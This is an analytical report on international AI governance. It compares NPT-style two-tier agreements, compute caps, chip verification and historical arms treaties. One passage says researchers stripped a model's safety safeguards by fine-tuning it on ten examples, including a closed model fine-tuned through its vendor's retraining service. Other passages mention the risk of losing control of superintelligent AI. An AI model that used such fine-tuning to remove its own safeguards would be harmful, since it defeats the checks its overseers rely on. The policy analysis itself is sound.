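In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the leading developers are far ahead of the rest. One company or a few build systems that others cannot easily copy, because they keep their methods secret and prevent distillation, in which rivals train cheaper models on the outputs of stronger ones. The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls, and moves further ahead of China. It can then restrict access to the models, and has reason to, since they could have serious military uses. Allies may lobby for privileged access, chiefly for their government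 agencies, while the public everywhere loses access to the strongest systems.

In Tiered Access, one of the three other worlds, the gap is large but progress is slow. The United States can still ration access, though the countries it excludes have more time to bargain or catch up. The gap is small in both Transform or Die, where progress is fast, and Adopt for Advantage, where it is slow. Export controls on models then achieve little, because a country that loses the best system can turn to one nearly as good. How quickly its companies and public services learn to use AI matters more, especially when progress is fast.

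The events of June suggest that the gap differs from task to task. According to Anthropic, freely available models matched Fable on the flaws in the Amazon report, but none matched Mythos at cyberattacks in general. A country could be close to the frontier in ordinary office work and far behind in the abilities that security agencies care about. Winter-Levy acknowledges that the two variables are also linked, because rapid progress that depends on huge amounts of computing would widen the leader's advantage.

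Governments have to choose a strategy before they know which scenario they will face. Some want their own national models, some want to pool resources, and others are concentrating on adoption. Winter-Levy thinks the safest investment is control of something the leading countries need, on the model of Taiwan's early support for its chip industry. Few countries have such an asset or could build one soon, so this advice is more useful to the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, than to Kenya.

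### Who is negotiating

The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, have begun to talk about it. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this.

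The United States issued its new chip rule just as Trump was leaving for that trip. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT together to restrain other countries, but in AI the leading country is still trying to hold back the second. That makes a joint plan to restrict everyone else harder to imagine.

Trump's main agreement on AI safety is with American companies. On 29 September 2026, he and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control, none of which covers which countries may have the models. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent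 committee of its board responsible for all of this.

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord makes self-regulation the official American response to a run of safety failures, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Foreign governments had no part in it, although their citizens use these companies' products.

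They do have a seat at the United Nations. On 6 and 7 July 2026 all 193 member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A panel of 40 scientists, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report there. The panel made no policy recommendations because it thought they would politicise its evidence. The United States sent a White House adviser to speak about AI adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues report that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

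China is building an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which its premier proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. The organization offers cooperation and has announced no limits on what members may build. The American counterpart, Pax Silica, is a non-binding partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals. After a summit in June 2026, it had 24 signatories, including the European Union.

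### What the other countries want

The United Nations collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments put "capacity-building" first, meaning help with skills, equipment and institutions, while most other groups, such as companies and researchers, put safety first. At China's AI conference in Shanghai later that month, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that governance was "not about regulating at the very beginning", because countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, points out that this matched the message of the hosts, who were courting developing countries with offers of training and infrastructure. But governments gave similar answers in the United Nations consultation, which had no such host.

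These demands are closer to Article IV of the NPT, on sharing peaceful technology, than to Article VI, on disarmament. Most governments seem to want more AI for themselves, and comparatively few have made restraining the two leaders their priority.

Many governments also want AI that nobody else can switch off. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes control over how AI is built, deployed and governed at home as a once niche concern that many countries now share. The UN panel traced the divide to who can influence the technology's development as well as who can use it. Independence is expensive, and Chatham House explains that a government might reasonably choose to depend on a superpower because it gets the most advanced systems quickly and avoids most of the cost of developing them. But it has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

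Such a government has more suppliers than it had a few years ago. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, finds that China, India and the Gulf states are all expanding what they offer to developing countries. But the Gulf states' data centres run largely on American chips, so a customer that buys from them may still depend on a licence from the US government.

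## What would happen to an AI agreement built like the NPT?

American export controls require nothing of the countries they exclude. Some researchers would add an agreement like the NPT, in which most states would accept limits on AI in return for a share of its benefits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it doesn't hold, because researchers can learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

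### Three proposals

The most detailed plan, the Secure Chips Agreement, builds on Article III of the NPT, which makes safeguards a condition of nuclear supplies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that its members refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that does not meet the standards of a new International AI Agency. To qualify, a country would have to make its companies assess the risks of very large training runs, protect their models from theft and submit them to independent tests. A country that failed could try again later. Like the IAEA, the agency would help spread the technology's benefits.

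The members would first set up a registry of advanced chips, which Belfield thinks could start with reports from only six companies. Auditors would later check chips at random. The chips could also help reveal smuggling. A server would send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply, which would arrive late if someone had moved the chip to another continent.

Belfield thinks the plan is feasible because few countries make the essential equipment. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could run it by themselves. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on a single company. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so stockpiling them would not let a country escape the rules for long.

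Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, analyse a broader arrangement that they call NPT+. A few states would keep the most advanced AI to themselves, agree on norms for using it, and compensate everyone else, partly by letting them use the models over the internet without holding a copy. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager do not firmly recommend NPT+. They think it is too early to tell whether it would work better than verified limits on all states or a single international developer.

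The third proposal, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Klein and Patrick, uses Article IV of the NPT as a model for sharing AI with poorer countries. Countries that received models, computing power or money would have to follow safety standards and refrain from certain kinds of development. Klein and Patrick compare this with the international funds that buy vaccines and medicines for poor countries, which leave those countries more freedom. They expect the conditions for AI to fall between the two, looser than the NPT's because AI is less directly linked to a catastrophic weapon than nuclear energy is.

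### From nuclear weapons to AI, part by part

None of the three is a draft treaty, but together they supply an AI version of most parts of the NPT.

| Part of the NPT | Likely AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Five nuclear-weapon states, fixed by date | The United States and China, or the chip-making countries and those they approve | The frontier moves, and China may be left out |
| Others give up nuclear weapons | Others give up the largest training runs, or hold advanced chips only under supervision | They lose economic benefits too |
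| IAEA safeguards | A chip registry, audits of data centres and tests of models | Anyone can copy a published model |
| Peaceful nuclear technology | Use of models over the internet, approved chips, money and training | The supplier can withdraw it |
| Article VI | Norms of use, or shared safety standards | No promise to give up anything |
| Negative security assurances | A promise not to attack or coerce others with AI | Violations may be hard to prove |

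The leaders would promise less than the nuclear powers did in 1968. Under NPT+ they would agree on how to use their systems and might disclose their military doctrines, but they could keep developing those systems. Belfield would hold the leaders' own companies to the agency's standards, which is more than the NPT's inspection rules require of the five nuclear-weapon states. But those standards cover how to train models safely and would not stop the leaders from moving further ahead. The other states would have no equivalent of Article VI to appeal to.

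Security assurances get even less attention. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a footnote that excluded states might need security guarantees as well as economic help. The closest equivalent to a negative security assurance would be a promise not to use frontier AI against these states, for example in cyberattacks. Such a promise would be harder to rely on than the nuclear one, because everybody would know if a state had used a nuclear weapon, but the victim of a cyberattack may never find out who was responsible or whether AI was involved.

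Many governments might care more about a promise not to cut off their access to AI. The IAEA has a bank of low-enriched uranium for members with safeguards in place that cannot get fuel elsewhere. An AI version might hold computing power, or copies of leading models, in a neutral country. The American order of June 2026, which took two models away from foreign users overnight, makes this look like a practical demand.

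### A frontier that moves

The NPT's drafters could use a past date to define the upper tier because it was clear which states had tested a nuclear weapon by then. Frontier AI has no equally clear threshold. A list of the leading states in 2026 might be out of date by 2030, and a future cut-off date would encourage governments to race to qualify before it.

Negotiators could instead cap the lower tier's compute, but a fixed cap would leave those states further behind each year. Suppose they could use no more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, the amount Belfield gives for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. He projects that the largest training run of 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much. Under the NPT, by contrast, a country that gave up nuclear weapons in 1968 has been giving up much the same thing ever since.

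The same cap would also become less effective, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed fell to a third every year (an invented figure), a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A country could then legally build what the cap was meant to prevent. The treaty's members could lower the cap, but it would then restrict more universities and small companies.

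Belfield avoids part of this problem by judging states on their conduct, so any country can qualify in principle. That is an improvement on a cutoff date that no new state can meet. But the chip-making countries would have the most influence over writing the standards and revising them as the technology changes. They could raise the standards just as a competitor was about to meet them, or make exceptions for friends, as the nuclear suppliers did for India in 2008.

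### What the excluded countries would lose

Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while a bomb normally needs about 90 per cent, so inspectors can allow one and forbid the other. AI has no such gap, since a model that repairs a bank's software may also be able to find ways to break into it.

For Emery-Xu and colleagues, one of the main tests of their idea is whether countries can enjoy the benefits of AI without having the technology itself or the inputs that create the major risks. If not, countries will not tolerate the restrictions for long. If an ordinary modern economy needs the same chips as advanced AI, the researchers think a regime restricting chips might be impossible to create.

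Belfield replies that the restrictions would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips. But he also says that companies need these chips to train models and to run them on a large scale. A country without them would lose data centres and some control over its own services, along with a possible weapon. It could still use foreign models over the internet, but only while the supplier and the supplier's government allowed it.

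In Pakistan's Express Tribune, *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026) compares this with Eisenhower's programme of sharing civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. The essay describes Washington as leasing American expertise to other countries while "retaining the right of eviction", and cites decades of sanctions against Pakistan. Those sanctions were a response to a real weapons programme. But the June order also affected universities and companies that had done nothing wrong, and the comparison with a lease is fair in their case.

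### Open-weight models and falling costs

The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer their weapons to anyone. An AI agreement would similarly need to forbid members of its upper tier to publish the weights of their best models. Hatz notes that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A government that obtains one centrifuge still has to build thousands more, while anyone who obtains a set of weights can copy it at almost no cost.

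Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 in January 2025 despite American restrictions on the chips it could buy. An agreement without China would leave out some of the most important publishers of these models.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access may make AI less safe. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects people who lose access to a supervised service to turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or models on their own computers, which would make their activity harder for regulators to see. Poorer countries would suffer most, because few of them can train their own models. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with AI chips.

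Gomes has good evidence that people evade restrictions. By December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. This is a serious leak, but a leading company uses far more chips to train one model. Gomes has less evidence that evasion has cancelled out the safety gained from restrictions, and accepts that limiting access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

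Developers' safeguards do not solve the problem. Researchers whom Gomes cites removed a model's safeguards by retraining it on ten examples for less than 20 cents. They did this to an open model and, through OpenAI's retraining service, to a closed one, so keeping weights secret does not prevent such tampering unless the company also controls retraining.

Falling prices make exclusion harder still. Gomes cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the price of running an already trained model at a given level of performance has been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about $11 in a year and just over $1 in two. But Gomes points out that training a model remains expensive and that the computing power for it is still becoming more concentrated. An agreement might therefore delay the spread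 of each new capability by a year or two without stopping it. The delay could be worthwhile if defenders used it to fix the flaws a new model could exploit.

Gomes and Belfield agree that chips are the best place to apply controls. But Gomes wants chips that record large training runs, so that more countries can safely have them, and would require several governments to approve any decision to restrict a chip remotely. The plan would reduce the power of the upper tier, but it would take years to work because older chips without these features would remain in use.

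### Companies as the owners

The nuclear-weapon states owned their bombs in 1968, whereas private companies own most of today's frontier models. Klein and Patrick say an agreement like the NPT would at least have to specify the legal responsibilities of the major companies, which have little financial reason to slow down.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see an advantage in this. States often break treaties, but companies have to obey the law wherever they do business, and even governments with no frontier AI can fine Google billions of dollars. They add that the advantage may not last, because negotiations might make governments notice how far they have fallen behind companies and take more control.

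Companies also want customers, so they press their governments to relax export controls. The political scientists observe that this pressure grows as a danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, Western governments replaced CoCom, their strict controls on exports to communist countries, with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. An AI agreement that prevented disasters might lose support in the same way.

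### Why China would refuse a junior place

Belfield thinks the International AI Agency would probably consist of American allies without China. He points out that his plan would still offer China more than the present controls do, since China could buy advanced chips if it proved it met the standards. But China would have to accept standards and inspections from an agency run by its rivals.

China's history makes such terms especially hard for its government to defend at home. After the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, Britain and other powers forced China to give up territory, limit its tariffs and exempt foreigners from its courts. Chinese people call these agreements the "unequal treaties", and the Communist Party presents ending that humiliation as one of its great achievements.

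Chinese officials now ask for equal standing. In July 2026 Xi called for a "just and equitable" system of AI governance, in a speech that MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites. In September China's foreign ministry sharply criticised an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that described AI as a race between democracies and authoritarian states. Lim (2026) writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that the Chinese government expects as much say as any other over AI standards.

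Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, gives a more practical reason for China's caution. According to APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Zhao said that China joins discussions but is "extremely cautious about making specific commitments that might tie its hands". In 2024 China declined to sign an international declaration on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi agreed to much the same principle in a meeting with President Biden. The setting may have mattered as much as the content, since Xi was then dealing with the United States as an equal.

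NIPP (2026), a hawkish American policy institute, claims less charitably that China favours arms control for AI because it is behind and intends to cheat while the United States complies. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can cheat while others comply, which is a good reason to insist on verification. But NIPP also cites Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany and left the victors armed. That example suggests that unequal terms can themselves give a government a reason to cheat.

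China has accepted some unequal arrangements that favor it. It denounced the NPT in the 1960s but joined in 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state, and it has a veto in the Security Council. It might well accept a place beside the United States in the upper tier of an AI agreement. That would embarrass a government that has been promising developing countries equal access to AI, but probably less than accepting second place would. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will reject any agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently second. He advises the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

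### The case for two tiers

Supporters can still argue that a two-tier agreement would be easier to reach and monitor than the alternatives. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than inspecting what a state does at home. With only a few developers, governments can identify violators more easily and rely partly on spying. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth state to get a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first. Great powers are also more willing to support an agreement that protects their lead.

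Almost every member has stayed in the NPT despite resenting its inequality, which is another argument for using it as a model. But members stayed largely because they wanted their neighbours to forgo nuclear weapons too. Most governments have less reason to fear a neighbour's AI, much of which will be used for office work, so a neighbour's promise to forgo it would matter less to them. They would have a stronger reason to stay in an AI agreement that covered only clearly dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons.

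Shared benefits might make up some of the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that a formal guarantee of a share can persuade weaker states to drop out of a technological race, which makes the race less reckless. Klein and Patrick argue that this may be harder for AI than it was for nuclear energy. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, so countries that wanted reactors had to accept strict conditions. Today a government that dislikes American conditions on AI can turn to China.

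A two-tier agreement depends on the United States and China acting together. Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

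China and the United States show a few signs of a common interest in AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that talks with China should aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The two governments could agree on that aim without ranking other states.

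Whether a two-tier agreement would make the world safer also depends on how the countries in the upper tier behave. Once a nuclear power can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security, which helped the United States and Russia agree on limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation might be enough for AI if developers learn to control their systems and gain little from taking further risks. If every advance instead gives developers a new reason to take risks, excluding other countries would reduce the number of developers who could cause a disaster, but the leaders could still cause one.

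## Could AI limits bind every state equally?

An AI treaty could do without tiers if it set one compute cap for every party, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed. Two later proposals set caps that differ by a factor of 10,000. A draft from an American research institute would cap training well below the level of today's leading models, while an Indian proposal would let everyone train models far larger than most countries could afford.

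### A cap below today's leading models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the institute's draft treaty in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

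The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must get approval first and accept monitoring, while smaller runs need no permission. The draft also bans research into much more efficient training, because better methods can achieve the same result with less computing. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must move to a declared site within 120 days.

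MIRI would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence either, so the institute chose a low limit on training compute, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff. A training run at that limit would cost around a million dollars. European Union law sets its threshold for models with systemic risk ten times higher, and California sets its threshold for "frontier" models a hundred times higher. Developers above those thresholds have extra duties, but they may still train their models.

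MIRI's draft makes exceptions for purposes, not countries. The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as safety tests, self-driving cars or medicine. But the United States and China would run the treaty as the first members of its Executive Council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present and give written approval before any run above 10²² FLOP, even one in India or Brazil. A challenge inspection would need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself, which no party to the CWC has the right to do.

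Scher and colleagues say this arrangement reflects which countries matter most to any AI agreement. They also allow lighter checks at military and intelligence data centres, though they admit this could hurt the treaty's prospects if governments see it as unfair. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads power more widely. Its council has fifteen members with one vote each, and a majority can approve a challenge inspection. But it reserves five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council, the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

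MIRI's proposed agreement would also constrain countries that didn't join. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties, though non-parties might still rent monitored chips abroad. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. As a last resort, parties could sabotage or bomb a facility if they had credible evidence of work towards superintelligence there, whether or not the country had joined. India refused to join the NPT and went on to build both reactors and bombs, and MIRI wants to prevent any country from similarly staying outside an AI agreement and building superintelligence.

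### A cap above them

In the mid-2025 essay *India's AI Gambit*, Sundeep Waslekar, head of the international think tank Strategic Foresight Group, proposes an "AI of Humanity Agreement", which he describes as an "inverse" NPT. It would cap training at 10²⁸ FLOP, initially for ten years, with a review every five, and he names no exceptions. The cap was 100,000 times the compute India's language models then used, so he expects it to restrain only a handful of very ambitious companies, mostly American and Chinese, while other countries catch up. India would recruit partners such as Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Saudi Arabia to bring the United States and China into negotiations.

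Waslekar admits that India is more likely to run short of capital, energy, hardware and talent than to hit a legal limit. He therefore also proposes a jointly governed research laboratory, modelled on the international fusion project ITER, and training centres in India, Brazil and South Africa. These would help most developing countries more than the cap would.

He also proposes limiting inference, which means running a trained model, to 10²¹ FLOP, but does not say over what period. If this is a total, it would let a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) process about 7 billion tokens, or pieces of words, which a popular service could reach in a day. If it is a limit per second, about a million H100s could run at once. Negotiators would have to specify the period.

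### One rule, different effects

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for every token of training text. About two of the six go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct the parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Meta released a model of about this size, Llama 3 70B, in April 2024, and Epoch AI puts its training at just under 10²⁵ FLOP. The example run is about six times MIRI's cap. To comply, the developer would have to shrink the model to 11 billion parameters or the training text to 2.4 trillion tokens. Waslekar's cap would allow a run almost 1,600 times as large as the example.

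The effect on the gap between states depends on where they start. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies seldom disclose such figures, so the true maximum may be higher. Waslekar's comparison implies about 10²³ FLOP for Indian models, a level that only two models in the world exceeded in 2020, according to Epoch AI. In the table below, the leader starts at Grok 4's level and the follower at India's.

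| | Leader's largest model (FLOP) | Follower's largest model (FLOP) | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any treaty | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²³ | 5,000 times |
| MIRI's cap, with older models still in use | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 500 times, then frozen |
| MIRI's cap, with larger models withdrawn | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | None |
| Waslekar's cap after ten years, if the follower's compute grows fivefold a year | 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ | None |
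| Waslekar's cap after ten years, if the follower's compute doubles every year | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ | 100 times |
| Waslekar's cap after ten years, if the follower can't afford any growth | 10²⁸ | 10²³ | 100,000 times |

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the leader would reach Waslekar's cap in under two years, and a follower growing equally fast would catch up in about seven. But a country that could not afford to increase its compute would end up further behind the United States than it started, even though the same cap would apply to both.

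Equal compute would not guarantee equal ability either, because more efficient methods make any fixed cap less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁸ FLOP today would take less than 2 × 10²³ FLOP in ten years, so the leaders could keep improving their models after they reached Waslekar's cap. Governments could lower the cap at a review, but it would begin to restrict the countries it was meant to help.

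Fairness and safety also conflict. Waslekar's cap appeals to followers because it leaves them so much room to train models, but if a dangerous system needs less than 10²⁸ FLOP, they could build one without exceeding the cap. MIRI's cap offers more protection but prohibits models that many countries would like to train for ordinary purposes.

### Models that already exist

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. MIRI's draft lets people keep using them, because many have publicly available weights and no government could recall every copy. It limits further training of these models to 10²³ FLOP. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that allows about 240 billion tokens of new text, which is probably enough to adapt it to another language. Inspectors would have to approve anything above a tenth of that.

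The public models would help countries that have none of their own, but they would remain behind the best private models, which belong mainly to American companies. The treaty's starting date would then preserve that lead, much as the NPT's cut-off date fixed which countries counted as nuclear-weapon states.

Negotiators could reduce this advantage by requiring companies to retire their largest models or give every party access to them. Inspectors can watch a state destroy its chemical weapons, but they could not be sure that no copy of a deleted model remained elsewhere. Shared access might be easier to check, but it would spread abilities that MIRI wants to contain. Waslekar's cap avoids the problem because no known model exceeds it.

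MIRI could leave existing models alone because Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 could not contribute much to building a superintelligence. They warn that once models can do a substantial part of AI research, a treaty must control how people use models as well as how they train them. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so a treaty negotiated now might need those more intrusive controls.

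### Which cap could inspectors enforce?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips is the first task to become unmanageable as a cap on training compute falls. Satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, but may miss smaller ones. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, 1,000 H100s could break MIRI's proposed cap in twelve days, but would need about 320 years to break Waslekar's.

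India's national AI mission aims to provide more than 38,000 AI chips as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). If these chips were all as fast as H100s and worked on one model, they could pass MIRI's cap in under eight hours but would take more than eight years to reach Waslekar's. MIRI's draft would therefore put Chinese and American inspectors in India's public data centres. India rejected the NPT partly because it feared China, and it would find those inspections very hard to accept.

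Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips that inspectors have already found, since inspectors can always have them switched off. But they report that hundreds of thousands, possibly millions, of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips have no known owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that such proposals depend on technology that is not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. An AI cap that nobody could verify would tempt governments to sign and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with the BWC.

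### Would the leading states give it up?

Great powers have almost never accepted and kept a total ban on a weapon they found useful, and the American government values frontier AI. In a June 2026 order, it treated two leading models as too sensitive for foreigners to use.

An army without gas can use explosives instead. The closest substitute for a frontier model is an older model, which may be good enough for office work but could lose to a newer one in a cyberattack. Frontier AI looks less attractive on another part of the military-utility test because its behaviour is hard to predict. Better defences may also reduce its value over time, though Scher and colleagues expect a period in which attackers could use AI before defenders had fixed their systems.

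The economic cost makes a ban even harder. The CWC let the chemical industry keep making most of its products, but MIRI's cap would stop AI companies from developing their main product. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the cap would hurt industry and financial markets, and that the United States would give up its lead.

A compute cap, however, falls short of a total ban, and great powers have accepted numerical limits on weapons they valued. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of warships, and the American-Soviet agreement of 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both agreements left the parties with enough of the weapon to keep relying on it. These precedents suggest that states would more readily accept a cap near the frontier than one far below it.

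### Renouncing what nobody can control

MIRI answers that a superintelligence would be useless to its owner because the owner could not control it, and that a government that built one would be in as much danger as its enemies. If that is right, the military-utility test supports a ban. President Nixon gave a similar reason for renouncing biological weapons.

Equal limits on AI can work only if governments believe the danger is real. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, and argue that no government should accept such odds. A leader might still accept them if a rival seemed certain to go ahead, since staying out would not remove the danger and would leave any benefits to the rival. Nixon could give up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, but Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States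 stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Even a government that fears superintelligence might reject a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the cap also covers systems that people already control reasonably well. A ban on superintelligence alone could also fail, as the 1899 ban on gas shells did, if a government decided that its own scientists had solved the control problem and the technology now looked useful.

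So the argument from control gives good reason to think a ban on superintelligence is possible, but not that one is close. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The United States and China have since begun talking about AI, but neither government has offered to stop training larger models.

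### Banning particular uses

Governments could instead ban some uses of AI models without restricting the models themselves. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers took this approach. It forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but lets them use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

The obvious candidate for an equal AI limit is a ban on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons. Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 to keep that decision under human control. Another candidate is a ban on AI help with making biological or chemical weapons. The BWC and CWC already forbid states to develop these weapons by any method, and under both treaties, whether a material is allowed depends largely on its purpose. An AI agreement could apply the same principle to models and oblige governments to make companies block requests for help with these weapons.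 The United States and China would lose little that they value, and countries without frontier models would take on the same duties while remaining free to build such models.

Such bans are much harder to verify than a limit on training. A large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks, while someone can misuse an existing model in minutes and leave no trace visible to a satellite. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check whether a developer is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. A ban on uses also depends on people deciding what the system does, so it offers little protection against the loss of control that MIRI fears most.

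## What makes unequal treaty duties easier to accept?

The leading states are unlikely to accept a compute cap low enough to make them equal with everyone else, so an agreement on frontier AI may have to give different states different duties. Two non-nuclear treaties have done this. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 favoured the stronger powers, and Japan, which had accepted a smaller fleet, left it after fourteen years. Every UN member has joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which favours the weaker countries.

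### Five battleships to three

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building bigger battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop building, scrap a list of named ships and fix their fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. The three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy the following February. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

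Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of American strength. According to Asada's *From Washington to London*, a study based on Japanese naval records, the navy's planners thought a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defender's. The American fleet would be 1.67 times as strong as Japan's if Japan had 60 per cent (1 ÷ 0.6), but only 1.43 times as strong if Japan had 70 per cent. American planners reasoned in much the same way, so they insisted on 60. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

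Japan accepted the lower figure mainly because it could not afford the naval race. According to the historian John Maurer's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, in The National Interest, the naval budget had risen more than fivefold since 1915, to almost a third of national spending, and the economy shrank by more than 8 per cent in 1921. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the delegation, had already told parliament that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. Without a treaty, Japan might well have fallen below 60 per cent.

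In return, he also got Article XIX, which barred new bases and fortifications on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines, from which the American fleet would have operated against Japan. Hughes gave up little, since he expected Congress to refuse the money for such bases, but Maurer thinks the exchange left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. Mukherjee (2022), in *Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period*, adds that Japan accepted restraints to keep its place among the great powers, as one of the conference's "Big Three".

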